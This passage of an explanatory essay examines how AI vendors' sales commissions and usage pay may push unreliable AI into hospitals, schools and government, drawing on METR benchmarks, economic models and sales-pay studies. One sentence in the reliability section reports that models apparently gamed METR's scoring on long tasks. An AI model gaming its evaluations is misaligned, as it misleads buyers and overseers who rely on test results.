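# Sales Incentives and the Deployment of AI Before It Is Reliable

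## How enterprise AI is sold, and the argument about sales pay

Enterprise AI is artificial intelligence that companies sell to organisations such as banks, hospitals, school districts and government departments. The company that sells a system is its vendor, whether or not it built the underlying model. The organisation that buys the system and uses it in its own work is the deployer. Vendors usually base part of their salespeople's pay on signed contracts or, increasingly, on how much the customer uses the product. Pay rarely depends on whether the product works for the customer. According to one argument in AI governance, this arrangement helps to put AI into hospitals, schools and other places where errors do serious harm, before anyone has shown that it is reliable enough for use there.

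The argument depends on details of go-to-market practice, the trade's term for how a vendor prices, promotes and sells a product and how it pays the people who do this work.

### From first contact to renewal

An imaginary hospital group wants a $500,000-a-year system to answer patients' questions about their bills. Its main contact at the vendor is a salesperson, usually called an account executive. Their early conversations cover discovery, which means finding out what the hospital group wants and who controls its budget, and qualification, which means judging whether it is likely enough to buy to be worth the time. When OpenAI advertised for an account director in New York, it asked for both skills and a record of meeting or exceeding revenue targets.

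A solutions engineer, the technical member of the sales team, next demonstrates the system and answers questions that the account executive can't. If the hospital likes the demonstration, the two sides agree on a pilot, a trial on a small part of the hospital's real work. The hospital's lawyers, security staff and purchasing department then review the terms, somebody senior signs the contract, and the rollout to the rest of the organisation begins. Before the contract expires, the vendor starts discussing a renewal, which it hopes will be larger.

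AI has shortened that textbook sequence. Amble and da Costa (2025), in *Need for Speed in AI Sales*, drew on conversations with sales leaders at AI companies and a survey of buyers by their own venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Many buyers now look at one or two products instead of inviting bids from the whole market. In the survey, 70% named speed of deployment as a top factor in dealing with AI vendors, and 57% expected a positive return within three months of purchase. Demonstrations now do much of what pilots used to do. According to the paper, the best sales teams run them from the first meeting in a test environment filled with the customer's own data or synthetic data, so the buyer may decide before its staff have used the system for a working day.

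Amble and da Costa invest in companies of this kind, and their piece is partly a guide to winning, but it is still good evidence of what vendors are aiming at. It also gives some reasons for vendors to be careful. Many buyers have added compliance checks for AI, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. And many large buyers who are disappointed by a first product don't try a second, which gives vendors a reason to avoid failures but also a strong reason to get in first.

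When a pilot takes place, it is a sales tool as well as a test. SaaStr's *Why OpenAI Doesn't Pay Sales Commission (And Why It Works)* (2025) is an interview with Maggie Hott, a sales leader at OpenAI, on a podcast about the software business. According to SaaStr's written summary, Hott aims to win every pilot by getting the customer's executives committed beforehand, setting the measures of success before the first day, and running each pilot from the same playbook. A careful tester would also set the measures in advance, but would have no target for how many trials should end in a purchase.

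After the contract is signed, vendor staff called forward deployed engineers work with the customer to connect the system to the customer's records and tune it to the customer's needs. A customer success team then watches over the account. Amble and da Costa note that customer success used to mean answering support requests and managing renewals, but AI companies now want people who will help the customer write instructions for the model and make sure it is in active use. Under usage pricing, the selling doesn't really stop. James Jackson, who worked under such a system at the data company Snowflake, told Everstage that "the deal is never really closed", because the seller is always looking for another use.

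A vendor may also sell through a channel partner, a separate company that resells or installs the product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount billed through those clouds as revenue and records the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. Partners can have their own incentive plans. OpenAI has sought a lead to design them, preferably someone who had handled "deployment funds" or similar pools of money on a scale of $50 million or more.

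Selling AI and installing it can be hard to separate. In May 2026 Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs set up a services firm to bring Claude quickly into companies' core operations, with Anthropic engineers on its team. The announcement, published by GIC (2026), one of the backers, described the investors' network of hundreds of companies as a base for growth.

### What a pay plan contains

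The standard design of sales pay is older than AI. Kwak describes it in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, from experience at two companies that sold large software systems. Each salesperson has a quota, the amount the vendor expects them to sell in a quarter or a year. They earn a commission, a percentage of each sale. Once their sales for the period pass a threshold, usually the quota, the percentage rises to a higher rate, called the accelerator.

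Suppose the plan sets an annual quota of $2 million and pays 10% commission on sales up to the quota and 20% on sales above it. A salesperson who sells exactly $2 million earns $200,000 in commission on top of salary. The commission on the hospital's $500,000 contract depends on how much the salesperson has already sold that year. It is $50,000 if they have sold $1 million and $100,000 if they have sold $2 million. If they have sold $1.8 million, they earn 10% on the first $200,000 of the contract and 20% on the remaining $300,000, for a total of $80,000.

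The count of sales toward quota resets to zero on 1 January. A salesperson who is past quota in December therefore loses $50,000 if the hospital takes a few more weeks to decide. They would earn more by cutting the price to $400,000 for a December signature, which would still pay them $80,000. Bunching contracts into one year also raises commission. Eight such contracts spread evenly over two years pay $400,000, while six in one year and two in the next pay $500,000 on the same total sales. Kwak summarises research by Ian Larkin in which salespeople at one software company timed their deals to take advantage of this. Kwak guesses that vendors tolerate it because an experienced sales force would see any new plan as a pay cut.

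Nothing in this arithmetic depends on whether the system gives patients the right answers.

Consumption-based pay changes what the vendor counts. Under it, some or all of the commission depends on how much of the product the customer uses. Snowflake's *Sales Compensation in a Consumption Pricing World* (2022) is the fullest public account by a company that made the switch. In territories with few existing customers, Snowflake might put 70% of a salesperson's target incentive on contracts signed and 30% on usage. In territories full of established customers it might reverse the two. Put the hospital's salesperson on the second split, below quota, and the $50,000 becomes roughly $15,000 at signature and $35,000 as the hospital uses what it has bought. (Real plans are messier, because usage has its own quota and its own accelerators.)

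Snowflake's case for the switch is that customers pay only for what they use, so usage follows value and the seller has a stake in the customer's success. This is plainly better than paying someone to sell software that nobody uses. But Snowflake also observed that usage tends to flatten once customers settle into a routine, and it expected salespeople to respond by finding new workloads. Customers can also spend more on usage than they should. In 2022 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was giving its sales staff incentives to lower customers' cloud bills. *Microsoft Mind-Bender* (Evans, 2022) contrasted this with Microsoft's earlier practice of paying sales staff more as customers consumed more.

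The last common element is the clawback, which lets the vendor recover commission it has already paid if the deal later fails a stated condition. Suppose the hospital may cancel within six months and does so in the fourth. The vendor recovers the $50,000 or $100,000 if the plan has a clawback for early cancellation; otherwise the salesperson keeps it. If cancellation is the only condition, the salesperson also keeps the commission when the hospital stays on with a system that makes mistakes.

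### How AI vendors pay their sellers

AI vendors have moved quickly towards charging by use. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from enterprise customers paying usage-based fees (Herrera and Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for regardless of how much its customers use. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet those commitments. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told analysts in April 2026 that any business in which the company charges per user "will become a per-user and usage business". Foley took this as a sign that usage pricing was close (*Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways*, 2026).

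Some vendors, though, are bringing back contracts that commit customers to large sums at signing. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they cannot cancel. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, now offers unlimited use of its AI agents for a fixed fee over two or three years. According to Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors*, Salesforce's chief revenue officer is content to lose money on some AI deals.

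Sales pay also doesn't change automatically when pricing does. Warwick Business School's *The Evolution of Commission and Incentives in a Consumption Economy* (2026), written with a company that sells pay-management software, says pay is often the last thing to change when a vendor starts charging by use. The difficulties include data and systems, and deciding who deserves credit when an account executive signs the customer and an engineer gets the system into use. Salespeople may also resist. In SAP's *Compensating sales for consumption-based pricing*, an adviser says a salesperson will usually prefer to sell a subscription because it pays them sooner. A vendor can therefore charge by use and still pay salespeople for signed contracts, or for a mix of contracts and use.

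AI companies disclose only part of how they pay their sales staff. Hott said in December 2025 that OpenAI paid no sales commission. SaaStr summarised the reasoning: sellers who are paid on their own deals hoard them and put short-term gains ahead of the customer. It added that going without commission is easier for a company that can offer competitive salaries and meaningful equity. Yet OpenAI has also advertised for a manager to run its "global variable compensation programs", including quotas and commission policies for sales, technical and partnership staff, in OpenAI's *Compensation Operations Manager*. A second advertisement, OpenAI's *GTM Incentive Design*, was for someone to help build the incentive and quota programmes, ideally with experience of usage-based revenue. Neither advertisement is dated. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI began without commissions and has been building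 a more conventional system as its sales force has grown, but it has not said so.

Anthropic advertised one sales job with on-target earnings, meaning base salary plus the target for commissions or bonuses, starting at $290,000 a year. That is hard to reconcile with a claim by CaptivateIQ, reporting on a 2026 talk by Snowflake's former revenue chief, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a "real" pay plan for its salespeople. However, CaptivateIQ sells software for such plans, and "real" may only mean mature. Microsoft has set its salespeople growth targets for particular AI products and lowered some of those targets in 2025, as Holmes reported in *Microsoft Lowers Sales Staff's Growth Targets For Newer AI Software* (2025).

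None of these documents includes commission rates, accelerator thresholds or clawback terms. The $2 million plan therefore illustrates the standard design, not any AI company's actual plan.

### The argument

The argument about sales pay has four premises and a conclusion.

1. *Pay for closing deals or raising usage changes what sellers do.* A salesperson who stands to earn $100,000 in December and $50,000 in January has a reason to want the hospital's signature now and little reason to propose a longer pilot. One who earns by usage has a reason to propose the next task for the system. Nobody has to lie. Sellers choose which examples to show, which customers to chase and which awkward questions to raise themselves.

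2. *Buyers often cannot judge reliability before they sign.* The hospital sees a demonstration that the vendor has prepared and perhaps a short pilot. It may lack the staff, the data or the time to find out how often the system goes wrong on its own patients, and some errors are too rare to turn up in a few weeks.

3. *Systems therefore enter high-stakes workflows too early.* A high-stakes workflow is a work process in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety, liberty or livelihood. Billing questions hardly qualify. But suppose usage levels off, and the salesperson suggests that the same system could sort patients' messages by urgency. The hospital agrees because the billing work went well, and no one has tested whether the system recognises a message that describes a heart attack.

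4. *The resulting costs fall largely on others, and the law returns too little of them to the vendor.* The patient whose message waits bears the injury. The hospital deals with the complaint and the repair. The vendor keeps its fees, and the salesperson keeps the commission, unless a contract, a court or a regulator sends enough of the loss back to them.

5. *So selling itself needs governing.* Rules about how developers build and test models would leave the pressure to sell where it was. The argument calls for measures aimed at what vendors claim, how they pay their sellers and the terms on which customers buy.

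The premises depend on one another. If buyers could tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, a pushy salesperson would mostly waste their time, and the worst outcome would be a bad discount. If vendors bore all the losses from failures, they would have reason to change a pay plan that produced them, just as a bank that keeps the loans it makes has reason to care whom its staff lend to. The argument requires only that commission and usage pay lead buyers to adopt AI too early more often, or in more dangerous places, than they otherwise would. Hospitals and schools have their own reasons to hurry, including tight budgets and the fear of falling behind, and some would buy too early even from a vendor that paid its sales staff a flat salary.

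## What it means for AI to be deployed before it is reliable

Demonstrated reliability is evidence that a system's error rates are acceptable for the task, based on tests in conditions like the buyer's. Premature deployment is the use of a system in a high-stakes workflow before anyone has that evidence. Because this depends on what people know at the time, a hospital that lets an untested system sort patients' messages has deployed it prematurely even if the system proves excellent. In the same way, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless even if nothing is coming. A well-tested system will still make mistakes, but at roughly the rate the hospital had agreed to accept.

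Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, found problems with three other ways to define a working AI product. The first is that it is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. The second is that it meets the expectations of everyone affected, but this is so broad that it covers most of AI ethics. The third is that it lives up to the vendor's claims. This is probably the worst test because the vendor chooses the claims, though it is the most tempting one in a discussion of selling. For example, a vendor that promises to sort 95% of messages within a minute could keep that promise even if its product missed every message about a heart attack.

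Raji and colleagues classified 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021. Some systems were given impossible tasks, some had engineering faults, some failed only once they were in use, and some were oversold. The researchers selected cases in which the technology had failed, so the total can't be used to estimate how often AI fails. But the cases show that a buyer can end up with a system that doesn't work even when no one has lied.

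### Capable, accurate, reliable

The message-sorting system is capable of its task if it can recognise a message that describes a heart attack, which one good demonstration would establish. Its average accuracy is the share of messages in a test collection that it sorts correctly. Its reliability at this hospital depends on more specific measures, above all how often it misses an emergency among the hospital's own patients, who may write in Spanish, misspell their medicines or mention chest pain only in the last line of a question about parking.

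The best-known measures of AI progress mostly track capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached about 17 hours on a set of largely software tasks, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that takes its figures from METR's data. The best models in late 2024 managed 15 to 30 minutes, so this is a very large advance. But the model succeeds at tasks of about 17 hours only half the time, which would be unacceptable in a job such as dispensing medicine.

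The tasks a model can complete are much shorter when it must succeed more often. The early Mythos Preview had an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had a 50% chance on tasks of about 12 hours and an 80% chance on tasks of about 70 minutes. Across the models that Metavert lists, the task length at 80% success was roughly four to ten times shorter than at 50%. Both lengths have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking as models improve.

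An 80% success rate is still far too low for sorting emergencies. METR gets both figures from a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a task of about 20 seconds. That number is too unreliable to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could badly distort the answer. Even the published figures are approximate, and METR warns that those above 16 hours are unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human completion times would shift the published figures by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The most-watched measure of AI progress is therefore of little use to a hospital that needs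 to know whether a system is right 99% or 99.9% of the time on a job that takes a nurse half a minute.

An agent that succeeds half the time may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR examined how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, performed on tasks of about that length. It succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A buyer could not have predicted from the average which of these results to expect on their own work.

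METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which called for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

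AI companies see the same unevenness in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform on its research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They passed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks that involved running trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is 33 times as long in estimates based on METR's benchmark as in OpenAI's internal results. The benchmark figure is an extrapolation, so the multiple may be well off, but METR's findings on messy work would lead one to expect a large gap. Even OpenAI, which knows these agents better than any customer could, had to measure them on its own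 work to find out where they fail.

Test results also depend on what the tester counts as success. Metavert notes that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, a sign that models were gaming the scoring. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it judged its billing system by how many enquiries it closed, because the count would include patients who gave up without an answer.

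### Small error rates in long processes and rare events

Suppose an AI agent processes an insurance claim in 50 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the claim, the agent has about a 60% chance of getting the claim right (0.99^50). To get 99% of claims right, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the same 1% of claims caused trouble at every step, 99% of claims would still come out right. If staff caught and fixed nine errors in ten as they occurred, each step would be 99.9% reliable and about 95% of claims would come out right. The 60% figure is therefore not a forecast for any particular system. A buyer who hears "99% accurate" should still ask whether that describes one step or the whole process, because a demonstration of one step can be flawless even if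 the whole process fails two times in five.

The second calculation concerns rare events. A hypothetical scanner at a school entrance detects 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 5% of harmless entries, and one entry in 10,000 involves a weapon. In a million entries, 100 involve weapons, and the scanner catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 49,995 of the other 999,900 entries, or about 555 false alarms for every weapon it finds.

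The scanner is right about 95% of the time overall. A scanner that never went off would be right 99.99% of the time, so average accuracy is a poor guide when the thing that matters is rare. At a site where one entry in 100 involved a weapon, the same scanner would raise between five and six false alarms for each real one. A vendor could honestly test it there and report the results to a school, and the school would still get a hundred times as many false alarms per weapon found as it expected. Both Evolv's weapons scanners in schools and the hospital software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have drawn complaints about false alarms.

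The scanner can still be useful, but whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what people do with the errors. If each false alarm takes a minute to clear, the school spends about nine hours searching bags for every weapon found, and some schools would gladly accept that. But guards who have cleared 500 laptops and umbrellas in a row may search the next bag less carefully, and then the school no longer gets the 90% detection rate it paid for.

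### Hard cases

Some deployments are hard to classify. Suppose nobody has tested the message-sorting system, but the nurses who sort messages now are overworked and often miss things. The system can be acceptable without being perfect. If nurses miss one emergency in 20 and tests show that the system misses one in 50, the hospital has good grounds for using it. But until someone runs those tests, deploying the system is premature, because the idea that it may do better than the nurses is a guess. Usually the nurses' error rate is a guess too, since few organisations have counted their own staff's errors.

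External validation, in which people other than the vendor test the system on data it was not built from, is much better evidence than a demonstration. How well one hospital's results apply to another depends on how the two sites differ. The scanner went from five or six false alarms per weapon found to about 555 because fewer people carried weapons, although the device was the same. A hospital with patients similar to those at the test site may need only a modest check of its own, but one whose patients mostly write in another language should start nearly from scratch. So should a hospital that puts the system to a new use, because a year of good answers about bills is almost no evidence that it will answer well about heart attacks.

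A rule against using untried systems would prevent anyone from ever trying one, so the test for a pilot is what it puts at risk. If nurses still read every message and the system's answers are only saved for later comparison, the high-stakes work doesn't yet depend on the system. If its answers decide who gets a call back today, the hospital has deployed it, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. Reversing the purchase later wouldn't undo the heart attack of a patient who wasn't called back.

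A pilot also has to leave open the option of not deploying the system. Raji and colleagues cite a facial recognition trial by New York's transit authority that had a reported error rate of 100%, but the programme still went ahead.

Vendors often say that their system only assists, and that staff will catch its errors. That can be true, but checking it means testing the system and the staff together. If the system gets 10% of cases wrong, 1% of cases will still be wrong after review when staff catch nine in ten errors, and 7% when they catch three in ten. Some errors never reach the staff. A nurse who reads only the messages marked urgent will spot the false alarms but won't see an emergency that the system filed under billing.

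### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection to waiting until AI is reliable is that waiting also leads to deaths and financial losses, because existing processes harm people. Those processes rarely had to pass a test before anyone adopted them. A hospital that demands two years of evidence before it replaces a bad process keeps using that process in the meantime.

This is correct but incomplete, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the hospital receives five emergency messages a week, or 260 a year, and nurses overlook 5% of them, which is 13. If the system would overlook 2%, delaying it for a year would lead to about eight additional missed emergencies. If it would overlook 15%, using it prematurely for a year would lead to 26 additional ones. A hospital that knew the system had one of these two error rates should use it untested only if it was at least 77% sure that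 the rate was 2%. Many buyers would feel surer than that after a polished demonstration, so it matters what their confidence is based on.

Testing the system on old messages is usually better than using it untested or waiting a year. If it correctly flags all 300 emergencies in a representative sample from the hospital's own records, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. Collecting 300 new emergencies at five a week would take more than a year, but two years of archives would hold about 520. Someone would have to find them, including those the nurses overlooked, perhaps by checking which patients turned up in the emergency department soon afterwards. This is tedious, but it takes weeks, and no patient goes without care in the meantime.

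Rapid progress strengthens the objection. METR estimates, as Metavert reports, that the length of task models can complete doubles about every four months, so a hospital that spends a year on a trial may end up with excellent evidence about a model that is already obsolete. But the hospital can rerun a test on archived messages whenever the vendor changes the model, and it should, because it hasn't tested the new version.

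The objection that people will die while a hospital waits is hardest to answer when people are dying now and there is no archive to test the system on. Raji and colleagues recall the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19, whose usefulness went untested for some time. Even then, a hospital could have kept its ordinary process running and used the system as a second opinion. It would mostly have given up the saving in staff time. In calmer circumstances too, the main harm from waiting is often financial. Money matters in a hospital, but saving it is a weaker reason than saving lives to rely on an untested system alone.

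How much evidence is needed depends on how bad an error is, whether anyone would notice it, and whether it can be corrected. For questions about bills, a short trial and some spot checks are enough, because a patient who gets a wrong answer can complain and get a refund. For sorting messages, the hospital should want the archive test, then a few weeks of running the system silently alongside the nurses, and after that regular checks of the messages it marks as routine.

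Decisions that can take away people's income or liberty require even stronger safeguards. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, according to Raji and colleagues. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Before using a system like that, a state should test it on old claims whose correct outcomes are known, require an official to examine the evidence before anyone loses money, and have an appeal process fast enough to correct errors before they bankrupt people.

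## Whether quotas and commissions change what sellers do

The vendor's account executive is well placed to suggest testing the system on the hospital's old messages, having probably seen other customers install the same product. But the test would take weeks, might end in no sale, and would add nothing to the commission if the system passed. Premise 1 of the argument about sales pay is that such incentives change how salespeople behave. Economists have two models that could explain this effect, and evidence from software companies, banks and other businesses on whether it occurs.

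### Paying for one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some parts of the job. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to teach whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

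In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for whatever it can measure. Suppose an account executive can spend an hour pressing the hospital for a signature, which raises their expected commission by $200, or looking for messages that the system might misread, which doesn't raise it. Both hours are equally tiring, so the executive earns the most by moving every hour from checking to closing the sale. That remains true if the $200 is cut to $50. The financial reason to prefer closing disappears only when the amount is zero.

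This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it for time. But a fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable amount of work when their pay doesn't depend on results, and many sales managers doubt that salespeople would.

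The model also supports dividing the job between two employees, one who does the measurable work for strong incentives and another who does the rest for weaker ones. A vendor's solutions engineer could be the second employee and tell the hospital frankly what the system gets wrong. This would work less well if the engineer also had a quota, as technical staff at OpenAI may.

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013), in *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, tested the theory in the field at a drug company in an emerging economy. They persuaded one division to replace its lump-sum bonus for reaching a quarterly quota with a commission on all sales above a lower threshold, set so that a team that just reached the old quota would earn the same as before. Across 458 sales territories, productivity rose by about 24%, with the largest gains among weaker performers, and salespeople manipulated the timing of orders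 less. But they also neglected unpaid tasks more, such as visiting doctors to explain the company's drugs. The company couldn't trace a later purchase to a particular visit. Under the commission plan, another sale always earned salespeople more, whereas under the bonus plan, those who had reached their quota had little more to gain from selling that quarter and so gave more attention to such tasks.

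The study compared the same division before and after the switch, so something else may account for part of the 24%. Visiting doctors is also marketing, so fewer visits did not necessarily harm any patients. Still, the pattern matches what Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted, and it appeared under a plan that the company had reason to regard as a success.

### The cut-off for making a sale

*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models the temptation for salespeople to be dishonest about what they know. Misselling means selling a product to a customer it doesn't suit, or selling it with misleading claims, but the paper models only unsuitable sales. In the model, the same employee finds customers and advises them on whether to buy. The employee has some idea of how likely a customer is to benefit, but the customer and the employer don't. If no sale takes place, the employer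 can't tell whether the employee was lazy or honestly advised a customer not to buy. The employer therefore has to pay for sales to get anyone to look for customers, and the employee then loses money by turning a customer away.

A simplified version of the model gives a rule for when to sell. Let *b* be the commission, *q* the chance that the product suits the customer, and *ρ* the amount the salesperson expects to lose if it doesn't, whether through a clawback, a lost job or a damaged reputation. A sale brings in *b* for certain and costs *ρ* with probability 1 − *q*. It is worth making when *b* − (1 − *q*)*ρ* is at least zero, which means when

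*q* ≥ 1 − *b*/*ρ*.

Suppose *ρ* is $200,000. For the hospital contract, a salesperson below quota earns a $50,000 commission, which puts the cut-off at 75%, and one above quota earns $100,000, which puts it at 50%. A salesperson who is past quota in December, and who thinks the system has a 60% chance of suiting the hospital, would recommend it then but advise against it in January, after the count resets, even though neither the hospital nor the system had changed. If *ρ* is no larger than the commission, the cut-off is zero and the salesperson gains by selling to anyone who will sign.

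In the original model, Inderst and Ottaviani use *ρ* for the employer's penalty and derive the salesperson's cut-off from pay alone. The salesperson receives a salary *w* if there is no sale, *w* + *b* for a sale that nobody contests, and nothing if an unsuitable sale is discovered, which happens with probability *ψ*. Their condition is equivalent to the rule above, with *ψ*(*w* + *b*) in place of *ρ*. If *w* is $150,000 and every unsuitable sale is discovered, the cut-off is again 75% for the $50,000 commission. For the $100,000 commission it is 60%, a little higher than in the simplified version, because the salesperson also has more commission to lose. If only half of unsuitable sales are discovered, the cut-offs fall to 50% and 20%.

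Detecting failures therefore matters, and it is difficult with AI. A hospital soon notices if its new system won't start, but if it never notices that the system misfiled an emergency, it won't complain to the vendor.

Neither version lets the salesperson wait to find out more. Suppose that in December the system has an 80% chance of suiting the hospital, a two-month pilot would show whether it does, and the commission falls from $100,000 to $50,000 on 1 January. With *ρ* at $200,000, selling immediately is worth $100,000 minus a 20% chance of losing $200,000, or $60,000. Running the pilot and selling in February only if the system passes is worth an 80% chance of $50,000, or $40,000, so the salesperson does better to skip the pilot. If the commission were $100,000 in both months, the pilot would be worth $80,000 and the salesperson would do better to run it. The same is true at $50,000 in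 both months, when the pilot is worth $40,000 and an immediate sale $10,000. In this example, the salesperson skips the pilot because the commission falls, not because it is large.

Inderst and Ottaviani show why it is expensive for a vendor to insist on a higher standard. If salespeople may sell only to customers who are very likely to benefit, they make fewer sales, so the commission on each sale has to be larger. The larger commission makes unsuitable sales more tempting, so the salary has to rise as well. The vendor therefore profits most by tolerating some sales that lose money after expected penalties, because preventing them would cost even more in pay. An owner who did the selling would set a higher standard.

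In the model, standards also fall when customers are harder to find, as they may be for a new product or a company entering a market. Competition can raise or lower standards, because lower prices make each sale less tempting but new rivals make customers scarcer. Enterprise AI is a new product with many new sellers, which suggests low standards. However, a famous AI company that customers already approach has less need to pay its staff heavily for finding them. The model gives more reason to worry about an obscure start-up that has to seek out every hospital it sells to.

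### Timing and discounts in software sales

The best evidence that accelerating commissions change behaviour comes from enterprise software, the business that AI vendors most resemble. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied a leading vendor whose commission rates rose as a salesperson sold more. The data covered almost 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, and Kwak put the average deal at about $350,000 and the average discount at over 30%. The blog post *REPOST* (2013), which describes Larkin's research, gives a typical industry commission scale of 2% at sales of $100,000, 8% at $1 million and as much as 25% at $8 million. A $350,000 deal would earn the salesperson $28,000 at the 8% rate and $87,500 at the top rate.

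For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it one quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. This cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. Larkin found that a deliberate vendor policy of charging some customers less than others didn't explain the pattern.

Larkin measured prices and timing, though, and the vendor bore the loss while customers got discounts. The study doesn't show that any customer bought unsuitable software. It does show that salespeople will cost their employer money to increase their commission, even though the employer records every price. They probably take no more care over customers' interests, which the employer hardly measures. A discount that expires on 31 December also gives a hospital a reason to sign before it has finished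 asking questions.

A reader with 25 years in enterprise software replied to Kwak that the pressure comes mainly from managers. Salespeople at the reader's companies could rarely give a 30% discount without approval, and most were below quota in any given quarter, so they had no accelerator to pursue. Larkin's comparison partly answers this, because general pressure from managers, who have quotas too, wouldn't by itself explain why discounts followed each salesperson's own financial position.

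Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied 7,492 sales managers and their 61,092 subordinates at 244 firms that used the same online service to process sales pay. Whether managers met their quotas depended on their teams' total sales. Benson compared managers whose success could depend on one subordinate's sales with managers who would clearly meet or miss their quotas anyway. The first group was more likely to keep poor performers and to lower their quotas. Managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explained an estimated 13–15% of these decisions. Both managers and salespeople beat their quotas by less than 5% almost four times as often as they missed them by less than 5%, which suggests that many worked hard, or manoeuvred, to finish just above quota.

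The person who should restrain an over-eager account executive in December may need the same hospital contract. Inderst and Ottaviani treat the employer as a single decision-maker that weighs the cost of misselling against the cost of preventing it. At a real vendor, the manager who approves the deal may be paid on this year's sales, while the cost of an unsuitable deal falls on another department next year.

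Evidence from company accounts points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Benson describes a 1998 study by Paul Oyer, which found that manufacturers' sales rise in the last quarter of their financial year. Steenburgh notes that they also dip in the first quarter of the next. Companies end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate this pattern from seasonal changes in sales, such as those around Christmas. The pattern fits the theory that annual quotas lead salespeople to hurry orders through, but company totals can't show which salespeople hurried which orders. Steenburgh examined records of individual salespeople and found that bonuses mainly made them work harder and did little to shift sales from one period to another.

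Quotas can also slow sales. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), the economist Harikesh Nair explains that salespeople who have already reached a quota may postpone further sales, and those who can't reach it may save their effort for the next period. An account executive with no chance of meeting this year's quota might be happy to let the hospital run a long pilot. Quotas therefore needn't make purchases earlier on average. The danger lies mainly in deals that can still count before a deadline, when a few more weeks of testing would cost the salesperson money.

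Some gaming affects customers. Benson cites the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet, where account managers with incentives to sell larger subscriptions overstated their clients' past usage, and lawsuits followed. An AI vendor that charges by use holds similar records, and its salespeople have a similar reason to overstate a customer's needs. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) draws on interviews in several industries and reports falsified data and invented customers among the common abuses. Such cases do not show how often gaming harms customers.

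### When a bank paid for volume

Testing whether quality falls requires changing some people's pay, leaving their colleagues' pay alone, and then following what happens to the things they sold. A large American bank did this in 2005. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) analysed the results in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, using data on more than 30,000 small-business loan applications and more than 130 loan officers.

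The bank's loan officers in New England had always received a fixed salary. For about half of them, the bank cut the salary by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the value of the loans they made, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. The bank chose who would switch according to which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. The assignment wasn't truly random, but the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike the year before.

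The bank wanted its officers to find new business, but applications neither increased nor improved. Officers on the new plan still made about 31% more loans, and their average loan was about 15% larger. They lent 17.4% of their borrowers more than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3.5% in the other group.

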